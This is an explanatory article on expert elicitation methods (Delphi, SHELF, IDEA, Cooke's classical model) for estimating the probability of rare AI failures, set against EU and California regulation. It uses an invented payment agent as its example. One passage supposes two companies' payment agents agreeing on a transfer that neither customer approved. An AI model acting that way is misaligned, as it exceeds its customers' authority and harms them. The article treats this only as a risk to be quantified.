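# Expert estimates of rare AI failures: elicitation methods, track record and limits

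## What the experts are asked to estimate

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from several experts and combining them. Engineers and scientists use it when they need a number to make a decision but have too little data to calculate one, such as how often a type of valve will jam during a reactor accident or how likely a quiet volcano is to erupt in the next ten years. The organisers choose the experts, give them written questions, record their answers and reasons, and combine the answers by a stated rule. The wider practice of quantifying the risk of rare accidents comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) single out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the landmark of that practice.

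Regulators and some AI developers now want such estimates for AI systems. This is difficult partly because the failures they care about most seldom appear in ordinary testing or have never happened.

### A payment agent and its target question

Take an AI agent that makes payments for customers. A customer asks it to settle the month's bills; the agent reads the invoices, works out what is due and sends instructions to the bank. Nearly always this goes well. Very rarely, the agent might send money that the customer never authorised, by a route that nobody can reverse. (The agent is invented, and so are the numbers attached to it below.)

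The question "How likely is it to fail?" is too vague to answer. One expert may count any payment to a wrong account as a failure, while another may count only money that the bank can't get back. If their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the agent or about the meaning of "fail". So the organisers write a target question, which is a question they want answered and whose answer nobody yet knows. It specifies the event, the unit, the period and the safeguards.

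The event comes first because risk has more than one part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, go back to a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, who treated a risk as a scenario, the likelihood of that scenario and its consequences. A good target question pins down the scenario and the consequences, so that the expert has only the likelihood left to judge. For the payment agent it might run:

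> Assume the agent handles ten million transactions across all customers between 1 January and 31 December 2027, with its spending limits and fraud filter switched on. Will it complete at least one payment of more than $100 that the customer's instructions did not cover and that the bank does not recover within thirty days?

That is clumsy, but someone with the bank's records for 2027 could answer it without asking what the authors meant.

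The size of the risk depends on whether it is measured per transaction, per customer or across the whole company. Suppose the agent fails once per million transactions. A customer who makes a hundred payments a year then faces a yearly risk of about one in ten thousand, which most people would ignore. The company handles ten million transactions a year, so it should expect roughly ten failures. If p is the chance of failure in one transaction and the n transactions are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million and n at ten million, this is about 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%.

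| Failure rate per transaction | Expected failures in ten million transactions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

The question also has to specify the safeguards, because an expert who assumes a fraud filter is estimating a different risk from one who forgets it. In the table, a filter that stops nine in ten bad payments moves the agent down one row, but the company still has a 63% chance of an irreversible loss within the year.

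That formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for software. Suppose instead that all the failures come from faulty updates, that each faulty update misdirects a thousand payments before anyone notices, and that one slips through every hundred years on average. The long-run rate is still one failure per million transactions, but the chance of any failure in a given year is now about 1%, and a year with a faulty update is a thousand times worse than one with a single misdirected payment. An expert who gives only a rate per transaction has not said whether the failures are independent or come in batches.

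### Seen, imagined and unimagined failures

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, as opposed to a single occurrence of it. How much information an expert has depends heavily on whether anyone has encountered the failure mode before, and there are three cases.

Some failures have been seen but are rare. For example, the agent might have paid an invoice twice on a handful of occasions because the bank's confirmation arrived late. Such failures can be counted, but a small trial may well miss them. If one occurs per million transactions, a test of ten thousand will find none 99% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap between a small test and a large deployment. The paper measures the probability that each query draws a given bad behaviour out of a language model, and finds that the largest such probabilities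 in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries. This made it possible to forecast whether behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis would appear across up to a thousand times more queries than had been tested. Going from ten thousand test payments to ten million real ones is also a thousandfold increase, so extrapolation from data may leave experts little to estimate for failures of this kind. However, the forecaster still has to name the behaviour beforehand.

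Other failures have been imagined but never observed, and most of an expert panel's work concerns these. For example, two companies' payment agents, bargaining over a disputed invoice, might agree on a transfer that neither customer approved. Even if no log contains such a case, experts can describe it, argue about what would have to go wrong, and build a risk model, which is a diagram of the steps from a hazard to a harm with a number attached to each step.

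There are also failures that no one has imagined. No example is possible, because describing such a failure would require imagining it. The inherited methods fit these failures worst. Classical risk assessment, as Jackson and colleagues point out, assumes that engineers can broadly identify the failure modes in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a pump with known parts and a known operating range, but much less so for a language model in an open-ended environment, because its decision logic is opaque and its errors can look like correct output.

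The wording of the target question determines whether the estimate should include failures nobody has imagined. The question above is about an outcome, an unrecovered payment outside the customer's instructions, so it covers every route to that outcome, including routes the experts haven't thought of, whereas a question about double payments after a late confirmation covers only one route. Experts may still answer the broad question by adding up the routes they can think of, which gives too low an estimate whenever they miss some.

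### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability, such as a 1% chance of failure next year, can be read as a long-run frequency or as a degree of belief. The long-run frequency is the share of transactions that would fail if the agent kept making payments under the same conditions indefinitely. A degree of belief is how strongly a particular person expects something, given what that person knows, and it is usually measured with bets. For example, an expert might choose between winning a prize if the agent fails next year and winning the same prize for drawing the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. If the expert has no preference, the expert's probability of failure is 1%.

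Elicitation requires experts to state probabilities as degrees of belief. If no one has observed a failure, there are no cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a question such as "Will it happen in 2027?" concerns a single year. Estimates for failures that have been observed, but rarely, also depend on belief. The company running an agent will probably replace the underlying model within months, so someone has to judge how far last year's logs apply to next year's agent, however good the logs are.

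Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as mainly epistemic, meaning that it comes from incomplete knowledge. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers build the systems by fitting billions of numbers to data rather than from a design that specifies how they will behave. Two competent people can therefore assign different probabilities to the same event without either making a calculation error.

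Both readings apply when an expert holds a belief about a frequency, and confusing them can produce large errors. Suppose an expert thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. At the first rate, a failure during the year is almost certain; at the second, it has a 1% chance. The expert's probability of at least one failure is therefore about 50%. If the organisers instead average the two rates first, to about one in two million, and put that into the formula, they get 99%. The usual remedy is to ask for a range or a full distribution for the rate and carry it through the calculation.

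A single probability estimate is to some extent just an opinion, but many estimates from the same expert can be checked for calibration. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out to be true. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they gave a 10% probability will happen, and about nine in ten of the ranges they were 90% sure of will contain the true value.

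Experts' estimates of rare failures are hard to check directly against outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of failure at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. The first gives a year without a failure a 99% chance and the second gives it 99.99%, so such a year provides organisers with almost no evidence about which expert to trust, even though the two estimates of failure differ a hundredfold.

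### Why regulators ask for estimates

Until recently this was mostly a matter for researchers. The law has since given it some urgency, without saying how anyone should do it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic" risks, broadly the large-scale harms that come with the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs said they had assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under the chapter's obligations. Companies that sign undertake to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".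 Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify these methods, and report that the field has no consensus on them either.

The Code also lets a company choose how to express its estimate. It may give a probability distribution, a single level such as "moderate", or a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The Code lists expert panels as one optional way to gather background information. It is more specific about safeguards. The company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. For the payment agent, this is close to asking the target question once for each condition.

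The AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* records that the companies that signed the Code have discussed pooling their forecasts into an industry-wide view. Those forecasts concern when models will reach dangerous levels of capability, not how likely a harm is.

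California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, takes a similar approach. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as conduct by the model without meaningful human oversight that would be theft if a human had done it. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments and the results. The law does not prescribe an assessment method or require a probability.

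One stray payment by the payment agent would fall far short of that definition, but a single fault that sent out 250,000 unauthorised payments averaging $5,000 would pass the billion-dollar threshold. The faulty-update scenario described earlier is therefore the one that matters under this law, and a rate per transaction would hide it. Lawyers could still argue over whether a machine's mistake resembles theft, which normally requires intent. The definition also requires a risk to be "foreseeable", and it is hard to see how a developer could report a failure that no one has imagined. The European text goes a little further by requiring signatories to include open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour.

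California's approach has spread, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It summarizes the design this way: companies choose their own risk practices, and public bodies check the claims. A public body can check an estimate only if the company has produced it in a checkable way.

### What would make an estimate credible

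An elicitation needs at least a clear question, for the reasons shown in the payment agent example. The other requirements concern the experts and the record they leave.

The organisers need to document who sat on the panel, what evidence they had, what each of them said before hearing the others, and how the answers were combined. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a number is an estimate or was chosen for convenience. In California the record may also have a legal use. Senate Bill 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A record of each expert's judgements and reasons seems a natural way to show both.

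Experts who know a great deal about payment systems may still be poor at putting accurate probabilities on statements about them. A year without the failure they were asked about won't show which experts are good at this, so organisers have to test them on other questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will.

Experts should give ranges that reflect their full uncertainty, which for rare failures often means very wide ranges. An expert who believes the agent's failure rate is between one in a million and one in a billion should say so, even though the company would much prefer a single figure. A narrow range that excludes the true rate does more damage than a wide one, because people will rely on it to set spending limits and buy insurance.

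Finally, someone must be able to compare the estimate with events later. The European Code touches on this by requiring signatories to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can work out how accurate its estimates were, at least roughly, at the end of 2027 if it wrote "between 1% and 5% during 2027" for each of forty different failures, but not if it wrote "moderate" for each.

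## Running a panel and wording the questions

Experts have to supply a range such as "between 1% and 5% during 2027", and an ordinary meeting is a poor way to get it. People adjust from the first number they hear, junior staff defer to senior staff, and two people can both say 2% while thinking of different events. The Delphi method, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and the IDEA protocol are widely used procedures for limiting these problems. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and whether the group has to agree.

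### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, keeps the experts apart. Each expert sends the organisers an estimate and the reasons for it. The organisers circulate an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates if they wish, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity reduces deference, so a junior engineer can more easily disagree with a famous professor. The written reasons help people discover that they misread the question or missed some evidence. However, the experts cannot question each other directly. An expert whose answer sits far from the others may also move towards the middle just because it is the middle, and the panel then loses useful information if that expert is the only one who knows how the bank's reversal system fails. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation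 using the Classical Method and SHELF*, also note that Delphi needs some adjustment before it can produce a full probability distribution.

SHELF elicits a probability distribution from the start, and it brings the experts together with a facilitator. The session opens with training in probability and a practice problem, since many specialists have never had to express their knowledge as probabilities. The experts then declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on, which helps the facilitator spot possible biases and helps the experts recall everything they know. Next, each expert privately writes down a minimum and a maximum for the unknown quantity, then a median, then the quartiles, which together with the median divide the distribution into four equally likely parts. The experts give the extremes first so that they don't fix on a central number and add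 only a small margin to each side. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's values, shows the group all the curves and asks the experts to explain the differences.

The group then has to settle on one distribution. Because its members may still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Suppose a fraud investigator puts the payment agent's failure rate near one in 100,000 and one of its developers puts it near one in a billion. Without changing their own estimates, both might accept that such an observer would spread some probability over the whole range between them. Finally, the facilitator reads back what the agreed distribution implies, for instance "this gives a 5% chance of more than one failure per 50,000 payments", and the group revises the distribution if that sounds wrong.

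In a 2019 elicitation for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two ways of averaging individual answers. The SHELF distribution did best, and both averages also beat the individual experts. But this was a single panel, and the SHELF answers followed a discussion, so the advantage may have come from the discussion rather than the consensus.

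Organisers who use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) let experts talk but never ask them to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Experts first study the questions alone and give private estimates. They then see how their answers compare with everyone else's, under code names, and discuss the reasons with a facilitator, who encourages those with the highest and lowest estimates to speak. Finally, they make a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The first private round lets experts form opinions without the group's influence, the discussion exposes misreadings and contrary evidence, and the second private round lets experts change their estimates or keep them without others watching.

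IDEA also has a characteristic way of asking. For the payment agent's failure rate, an expert would answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest the rate could plausibly be?
2. What is the highest it could plausibly be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true rate lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes the expert consider why the rate might be low and why it might be high before settling on a best estimate. The fourth question addresses overconfidence. People asked for a "90% range" usually make it too narrow, but people who choose a range and then say how sure they are of it do better, according to an earlier experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite.

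The organisers then have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Hemming and colleagues converted everything to 80% by stretching or shrinking each side in proportion, so a range that an expert was 60% sure of became a third wider on each side of the best guess. For rare failures, this method can produce impossible values. If an expert is 60% sure that the rate lies between one in a billion and one in a million, with a best guess of one in ten million, stretching the lower side by a third gives a negative failure rate. Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at zero, which was reasonable for counts of starfish, but the payment company would read a lower bound of zero as meaning that failure might be impossible. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step has equal length, gives a range from about one in 4.6 billion to one in 460,000.

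### How much the discussion helps

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef in 2016. They assigned 76 people at random to eight groups and asked for 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as water temperatures and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a particular reef. They could check 13 of the answers. (The turtle question fell through because the agency changed how it counted stranded turtles, a hazard for anyone who writes a target question around somebody else's records.)

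In the first round, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth for nine of the 13 questions. After the discussion they contained it for ten, close to the ideal, and had not become wider on average. Participants changed a median of three of their 13 best guesses. Of the 44 people who changed at least one, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved less. When a group's best guess moved, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

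Some of the largest gains came from correcting misunderstandings of the questions. Two questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed the wording. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, then lowered this to 0.6 during the discussion; the answer was 0.14. The first estimate was several hundred times too high, even though participants could look up the counts for previous years, so a panel on AI failures should expect similar errors.

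The study had no control group, so the second-round gains might have come from asking people twice rather than from what they told each other. Because everyone answered in the four-question format, the reef results also can't show whether the format helped. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) used IDEA to forecast geopolitical events, and it performed well against an equally weighted pool of forecasts and a prediction market, where people trade bets on the outcome. Neither study was about very small probabilities. Together they give decent grounds for private estimates, discussion and averaging, but they don't show that experts who follow these steps can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

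In the reef study, neither years of experience nor how highly participants rated their own knowledge predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their peers had recommended. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 second-round participants pooled. About a quarter dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting ten to twelve people.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

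The strongest evidence that wording matters for small probabilities comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, a contest between specialists and superforecasters. When the 912 survey respondents, all college graduates, answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

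The institute then surveyed the same sample again, using a different response format. It showed people ten events with known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction overall and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the earlier medians by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

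The lower second answers may not be due to the odds format, because the second form also supplied examples and the respondents were answering for a second time. People who are shown a list of very rare events after they have already answered may reasonably take it as a hint that their first answer was too high. Separating these effects would take four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one of each pair given examples. The examples can also be written as percentages, with the lightning one becoming 0.0003%.

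Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey that left out the rarest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have used it to mean "as unlikely as anything you've shown me". The original medians fit this reading, since both lie within a factor of three of the newborn-president example. It is not known how much effect the odds format would have without any examples.

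The experiment also doesn't show which answer is better. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, so the figure is repeatable, but a biased form of the question can produce the same answer every time. Karger thinks that most people have little feel for probabilities of 1% or less, because the uncertain events of daily life are seldom that rare. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second form of the question on specialists or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less than the public's, since many of them already have a considered view and some practice with probabilities. Even if the change were a thousand times smaller, their estimates would still shift by a factor of several hundred.

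### Why small probabilities move so easily

One likely cause is anchoring, in which a number that people have seen or thought of beforehand influences their answer. Examples and earlier estimates can both be anchors. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. The answer scale can also be an anchor. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who means "very unlikely" will tend to say 1% or 2%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

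A second cause is partition dependence, which Fox and Clemen have studied. When people divide probability among categories, their answers tend towards an even split, so the result depends on how the organisers drew up the categories. With two categories, "failure" and "no failure", an even split gives failure 50%. If the organisers replace "failure" with "double payment", "wrong account" and "unauthorised transfer", an even split gives those three a total of 75%.

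Even a small drift toward giving every category equal probability can badly distort an estimate of a rare event. Suppose an expert's answer puts 95% weight on their considered belief and 5% on an even split across n categories. If they believe the probability of failure is p, and k of the categories count as failure, their answer is 0.95p + 0.05(k/n). The 5% is made up, but any weight on the even split pulls the answer toward k/n.

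| Considered belief in failure | Answer with two categories | Answer with four categories |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.5% | 41.8% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The drift hardly matters when an expert believes the probability is 40%, but it makes up almost all of the answer when the expert believes the probability is one in a million. An expert who believed it was one in a billion would give practically the same answer.

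Something similar can happen when experts mark probabilities on a line. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from medical specialists. The specialists marked several answers on a single line from 0 to 1, and seemed to space the marks for appearance. Choices between lotteries, like the bet with the urn of a hundred balls, worked no better. The specialists found the lotteries hard to picture for rare situations, and the method took far too long. To represent a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the urn would need a million balls.

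Splitting an event into parts can also lead people to give the parts a higher total probability than they give the whole event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn of this effect, known as subadditivity, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For example, a panel might put the chance of an unrecovered payment in 2027 at 1%, but also give a 1% chance that the first such payment of the year will fall in each quarter. The quarterly answers add up to 4%, so at least one of the panel's answers must be wrong. An organiser can find this contradiction before 2027 ends, but can't tell from it which answer to change.

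People often treat a tiny chance as zero until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock compare this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, where measuring something disturbs it. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that people overestimate rare events when they judge probabilities, but give them too little weight in repeated choices. An engineer who ships an update every week after a year of clean logs may therefore be neglecting a risk that they would overstate on a panel. If so, a panel is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the chance of a vividly described AI failure, and may still underestimate the chance of failures that nobody thought to describe.

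### A question with three readings

A report can also misdescribe the question that experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that regularly forecasts the progress of AI. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid one in 2030. The institute's report originally presented the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question in a third way, as asking for the probability that the panellists would choose that scenario.

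The fraction of a panel that gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right are different quantities, even when both are percentages. An expert might think there is a 10% chance that progress will be rapid, and expect 80% of panellists to say it is rapid if it is, and 15% to say so if it isn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is more than twice the expert's own probability of rapid progress. The scoring rule that LEAP used penalises the square of the error, which makes 21.5% the expert's best answer. A rule that penalised the absolute error would make 15% the best answer for the same beliefs.

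After readers pointed out the mismatch, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that the question can be scored by counting the panel's votes, whereas people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. Those are fair points, but correcting the text can't recover what each respondent had in mind, and at least one said afterwards that he had answered the simpler question about AI progress. The better remedy is to ask two questions, one about what the expert believes and one that can be scored.

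Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, and an expert who expected less progress still had to divide the answers among the three options. Partition dependence could push up the figure for rapid progress. A form about payment failures would have the same flaw if its lowest option were "less than 1%".

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

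Asking for odds is the simplest remedy, and it lets experts express very small probabilities. The research on formats is mixed, and much of it is about how people read probabilities, not how experts produce them. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. However, *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. For the payment agent, a sensible compromise is to use a fixed denominator, such as failures per billion transactions, and show the equivalent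 percentage and odds alongside. This should prevent some arithmetic errors, but there is no evidence yet that it makes experts more accurate.

Comparison with known risks has received more attention. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) proposed giving forecasters a reference point, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and asking whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Karger demonstrated this to Rodriguez during their interview. Rodriguez first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as roughly one in 50,000.

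That example covers only one person and one question, chosen by someone who knew the answer. But it shows how to test the method, because researchers can look up how many people die of stings and see which way of asking gets people closest. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, which had a few hundred participants at the time. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but he did not yet know whether that would hold up, or whether reference risks improve answers more than they anchor them. The survey with the shortened list is a reason for caution, because if a panel's answers follow the rarest example on the sheet, the organisers' choice of examples determines the estimate.

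In a comment on the institute's post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. The expert would pick a tenfold bracket, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and then narrow it down. This makes people think in ratios and doesn't require them to know anything about lightning. However, Pinsent offered no test of the method, and the brackets are themselves categories. An unsure expert will probably be drawn to the middle of whichever list is on the form, and a list that ends at 1 in 10,000 has a different middle from one that ends at 1 in 10 billion. Letting experts choose their own cut-off points, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose for quantities such as death tolls, would avoid that pull toward the middle.

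Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose a logarithmic scoring rule, which separates small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score does. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 0.01%, and it happens. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), they score 1.960 and 1.9996, so the second forecaster does barely worse despite giving the event a hundredth of the probability. Under the logarithmic score they get −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecaster who had said "impossible" would get minus infinity. This gives people a reason to think hard about the difference between 1% and 0.01%, but they still need the ability to tell the two apart, for which the three suggest practice in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities.

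Until results from such tests are available, a company can measure the effect of wording on its own panel by giving a random half of the experts a form in percentages and the other half a form in failures per billion, with no examples on either. A panel of ten would be too small to reveal a modest difference, but a gap like the one in the public survey would be hard to overlook. If the two halves differ by a factor of a hundred, the company's final range should span at least that factor, however confident each expert was. Karger similarly advises people who use the tournament's forecasts in their own models to add uncertainty, because part of any estimate may come from the way the organisers asked for it.

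## Seed questions and calibration weighting

The IDEA protocol gives every expert's answer the same weight in the final average. That wastes information if some experts are much better than others, but the reef results suggest that organisers can't pick out the good ones by experience or reputation. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, gives the experts a test and weights their answers by their scores.

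The test consists of seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon know. For the payment agent, a seed might ask how many fraudulent card payments a national regulator will report for last quarter. General-knowledge questions are not an adequate substitute. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) cites research in which performance on almanac questions did not predict performance on questions from an expert's field. Finding suitable seeds for AI failures is a separate problem, so the example assumes for now that the organisers have twenty good ones.

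### How the scoring works

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the true answer. These values divide the range of possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into the bins in the shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the true answers are known, the organisers calculate the shares s that fell into each bin.

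The calibration score measures how well s matches p. The organisers first calculate

T = 2N · Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seeds and the sum runs over the four bins, with an empty bin adding nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds T. (The chi-square distribution describes how large T tends to get through luck alone. There are 3 degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one, which leaves only three free to vary.)

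The score is how often chance would produce a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were exactly right. This is a p-value, not the probability that the expert is right, and the model is named after the classical hypothesis tests that use p-values. A score near 1 means that the seed questions give no reason to doubt the expert, while a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

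Suppose a fraud analyst and a software engineer each answer twenty seed questions. The true values fall 1, 9, 9, 1 across the analyst's bins. This matches p exactly, so T is 0 and the calibration score is 1. They fall 5, 5, 5, 5 across the engineer's bins, so the engineer's 90% ranges contained the true value only half the time. Each outer bin holds 25% of the values instead of 5%, and each inner bin holds 25% instead of 45%. The sum is 0.5 ln(5) + 0.5 ln(0.556), or 0.511, so T is 40 × 0.511 = 20.4, and the score is about 0.00014.

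| True answers in the four bins | 90% ranges containing the truth | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | 18 of 20 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

The score hardly drops for the first couple of extra misses, then falls sharply. It also penalizes estimates that consistently err in one direction, as the last row shows for an expert whose ranges are the right width but whose medians are too low for 16 of the 20 questions.

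The calibration score does not measure the size of a miss. If an expert gives one in a million as the top of the range for some failure rate, a true rate of one in 900,000 falls in the same outer bin as a true rate of one in ten, and the expert loses the same number of points. Seeds come in different units, and bins let the organisers combine results for dollars, days and failures without deciding how many days are as bad as a dollar. But the omission is worrying for rare failures, because being wrong by a factor of 100,000 could ruin the company, while being wrong by 10% would not.

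Scoring calibration alone would also do little to penalise vagueness. An expert whose enormous ranges contained all twenty answers, ten on each side of the median, would still score 0.24. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution. For each seed, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. The background spreads probability evenly over that interval, either on an ordinary scale or on a logarithmic one, which suits failure rates that span many powers of ten. The expert's information on that seed is Σ p ln(p/r), summed over the expert's bins, where p is the bin's probability and r is the share of the interval it covers. The information score is the average over the seeds.

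Suppose a seed question has a background range of 0 to 100. An expert who gives 20, 30 and 40 as the three points scores 1.16. Halving the width of the expert's range, to 25, 30 and 35, raises the score to 1.77. The background range depends on what everyone else answered, so a single extreme answer widens it and makes all the other experts look better informed.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The organisers divide each weight by the total and use the results to average the experts' distributions on the target question. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does. Halving a range raised the information score by about half, whereas the analyst's calibration score is 7,000 times the engineer's. If the analyst's average information score is 1.16 and the engineer's is 1.77, the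 engineer still gets only 0.02% of the weight. With the same narrow ranges and a 3, 7, 7, 3 pattern, the engineer would get 14%.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the cutoff is needed to prove that experts can maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating what they really believe. The proof does not determine where the cutoff should be, so the organisers try different values, score each resulting average on the seeds as though it were one more expert, and keep the cutoff whose average has the highest product of calibration and information. This gives "optimised" weights. With the cutoff at zero, every expert keeps some weight, however small.

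### Does it beat a plain average?

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels, with 521 experts in total, that paying clients had commissioned on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. They scored performance weights, equal weights and the best single expert by multiplying calibration by information on the seed questions. Performance weights scored higher than both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15, they gave all the weight to one person and so tied with the best expert. The best expert scored highest in two panels, and equal weights in one, on ammonia. Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem guarantees this result and that the case for performance weights rests on experience.

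However, these scores come from the same seeds that the organisers used to set the weights and the cutoff, and any method looks good on the data used to tune it. In 2008 Robert Clemen asked how well the weights would do on questions not used to set them. The answers to the target questions seldom become known, so researchers have instead held back some of the seeds, calculated the weights from the rest, and checked the weighted average against the held-back answers.

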